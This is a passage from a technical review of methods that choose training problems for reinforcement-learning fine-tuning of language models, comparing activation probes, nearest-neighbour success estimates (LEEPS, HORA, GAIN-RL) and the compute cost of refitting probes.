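Their method, HORA, takes a batch of 60 problems and samples eight answers to each. It then distributes another 1,440 answers, giving each to the problem where one more attempt is most likely to add a first correct answer to the new ones. For this it needs an estimate of each problem's success rate. The standard version starts from a neutral guess of 50%. The alternative starts from a linear probe on the final token's activation, 60% of the way through the untrained model. If the probe predicts p̂ and c of the eight answers are right, the estimate is

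(2p̂ + c) / (2 + 8)

The probe therefore counts as much as two sampled answers. With c = 4, changing p̂ from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the estimate only from 0.44 to 0.56. Wang and colleagues also tried updating the probe during training and using a learned weight for its prediction.

None of these versions was clearly better than the neutral guess. After training, the neutral version of Qwen2.5-3B solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems (21 problems) at least once in 1,024 attempts, and the best version with a predictor solved 66.7% (20 problems). On an AMC test set, some predictors were slightly ahead for intermediate numbers of attempts, but the neutral version caught up by 256 attempts.

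This is a hard test for a probe, because every problem already had eight answers when the probe's prediction was used. It shows that a probe adds little when fresh samples are available, but a probe may still be useful for deciding which problems to sample.

In *LEEPS*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do use activations for that decision, but with nearest neighbours instead of a linear probe. Before training, they store the final token's activation for each of about 17,900 problems and find which other problems have the most similar activations. To estimate the success rate of a problem the model hasn't tried, they average the latest success rates of up to 64 neighbours, weighted by similarity. If three neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and success rates of 25%, 50% and 0%, the estimate is (0.9 × 25% + 0.8 × 50% + 0.7 × 0%) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26%.

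Each batch mixes problems that gave a useful group last time with problems that the model has not tried or that gave a useless group last time. Activations help choose only the second kind, and the method favours those with estimated success rates near 50%. These estimates can follow the model's progress because its success rates change, even though the stored activations stay fixed.

The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks and the number of answers that each method generated.

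| Selection method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (plain GRPO) | 37.0 | 573,000 | 45.2 | 369,000 |
| Sample first, discard useless groups | 38.0 | 1,260,000 | 45.6 | 768,000 |
| Best method using only past results | 38.2 | 573,000 | 45.8 | 369,000 |
| LEEPS | 39.2 | 573,000 | 47.5 | 369,000 |

LEEPS beats random selection by about 2 points and filtering by 1 to 2 points, and it uses less than half as many answers as filtering. When Liang and colleagues replaced only the neighbour estimates with random choice, the scores fell to 37.5 and 45.9, so the activations account for most of the gain.

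Repeated runs are needed to confirm these margins, because about three quarters of the 7B model's lead over the best method using past results comes from two contests with 70 problems in total, and each score is the method's best during training. The result on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is useful given the warning about Qwen2.5-Math. On the Llama model, LEEPS scored 24.3, random selection scored 22.6, and the best other method with the same number of answers scored 23.1. Filtering scored 24.2 but needed 3.8 times as many answers as LEEPS.

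Some methods use activations without any success rates. *Angles Don't Lie* (Wang, Ke et al., 2025) argues that fixed difficulty levels fit individual models poorly. When two small models answered the same 100 GSM8K problems ten times each, their success rates on individual problems differed markedly. The paper's method, GAIN-RL, therefore orders problems by the angles between the model's own activations for different tokens. It starts with problems whose activations point in similar directions, since these tend to produce larger updates to the model. The paper reports training more than 2.5 times faster than with plain GRPO. This ordering doesn't depend on a difficulty label, so the result supports using activations in a curriculum but not difficulty probes in particular.

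*Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) also works without labels, but needs one full answer per problem to measure how far the activation moves from the start of the answer to the end. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) scores problems from the opening tokens of an answer, using probabilities instead of activations. Its scoring is 3.7 to 9.1 times more efficient than an earlier method's.

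### The cost of refitting a probe

Refitting a probe takes much less compute than sampling answers to every problem. Measuring success rates just once, with eight answers to each of the 17,900 problems in the LEEPS experiments, would require about 143,000 answers, or 39% as many as the 7B model generated during training.

A probe needs current activations and labels. Liang and colleagues took 292 seconds to run the 7B model on all the problems and build the lists of neighbours. The whole training run took 12.1 hours. Repeating this step every 20 training steps, or nine times in a run of 180, would take about 44 minutes, which is 6% of the training time. A linear probe would take less time, since it doesn't need the neighbours and the regression takes seconds.

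GRPO produces labels for the probe as a by-product. Each step in these experiments generates eight answers to each of 256 problems, so two steps give success rates for about 500 problems, as many as some earlier studies used for their probes. These labels are noisy, with a standard error of up to 0.18, and they cover only problems that the selection method chose. If it avoids problems that look too hard, there will be no new labels to correct the probe when those problems become solvable. Including some random problems in each batch would reduce this bias.

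Methods that keep a running success rate for each problem, such as the one in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), reuse the same answers and don't need activations. A probe can improve on them only for problems that the model hasn't tried recently. Initial estimates from a smaller model serve the same purpose but take more compute. Sha and colleagues needed 4,000 answers from the 3B model. Adding their method to one that discards useless groups saved about 875 answers from the 7B model per run. If the compute per answer is proportional to the model's size, the savings equal the compute used for the initial estimates after about two runs on the same problems.

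A probe may predict 50% because the model solves the problem half the time, or only because the probe has too little information and defaults to the average. If the true rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that a group of eight attempts is useful, with both successes and failures, is 1 − 2/9, or 0.78, rather than the 0.99 for a true rate of 50%. A selection method that ignores this will fill its batches with problems whose difficulty the probe can't predict well.

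A trainer could use less compute by keeping a fixed ranking and sampling a few fresh answers to find which part of it is currently useful. For example, the trainer could sample eight answers to each of 100 problems spread evenly along the ranking and see where success rates lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The stable ranking that Li and colleagues found suggests this could work for a probe fitted to the model's own success rates. A human-difficulty probe would need the same check, and its ranking would be less reliable wherever the model's strengths differ from those of students.
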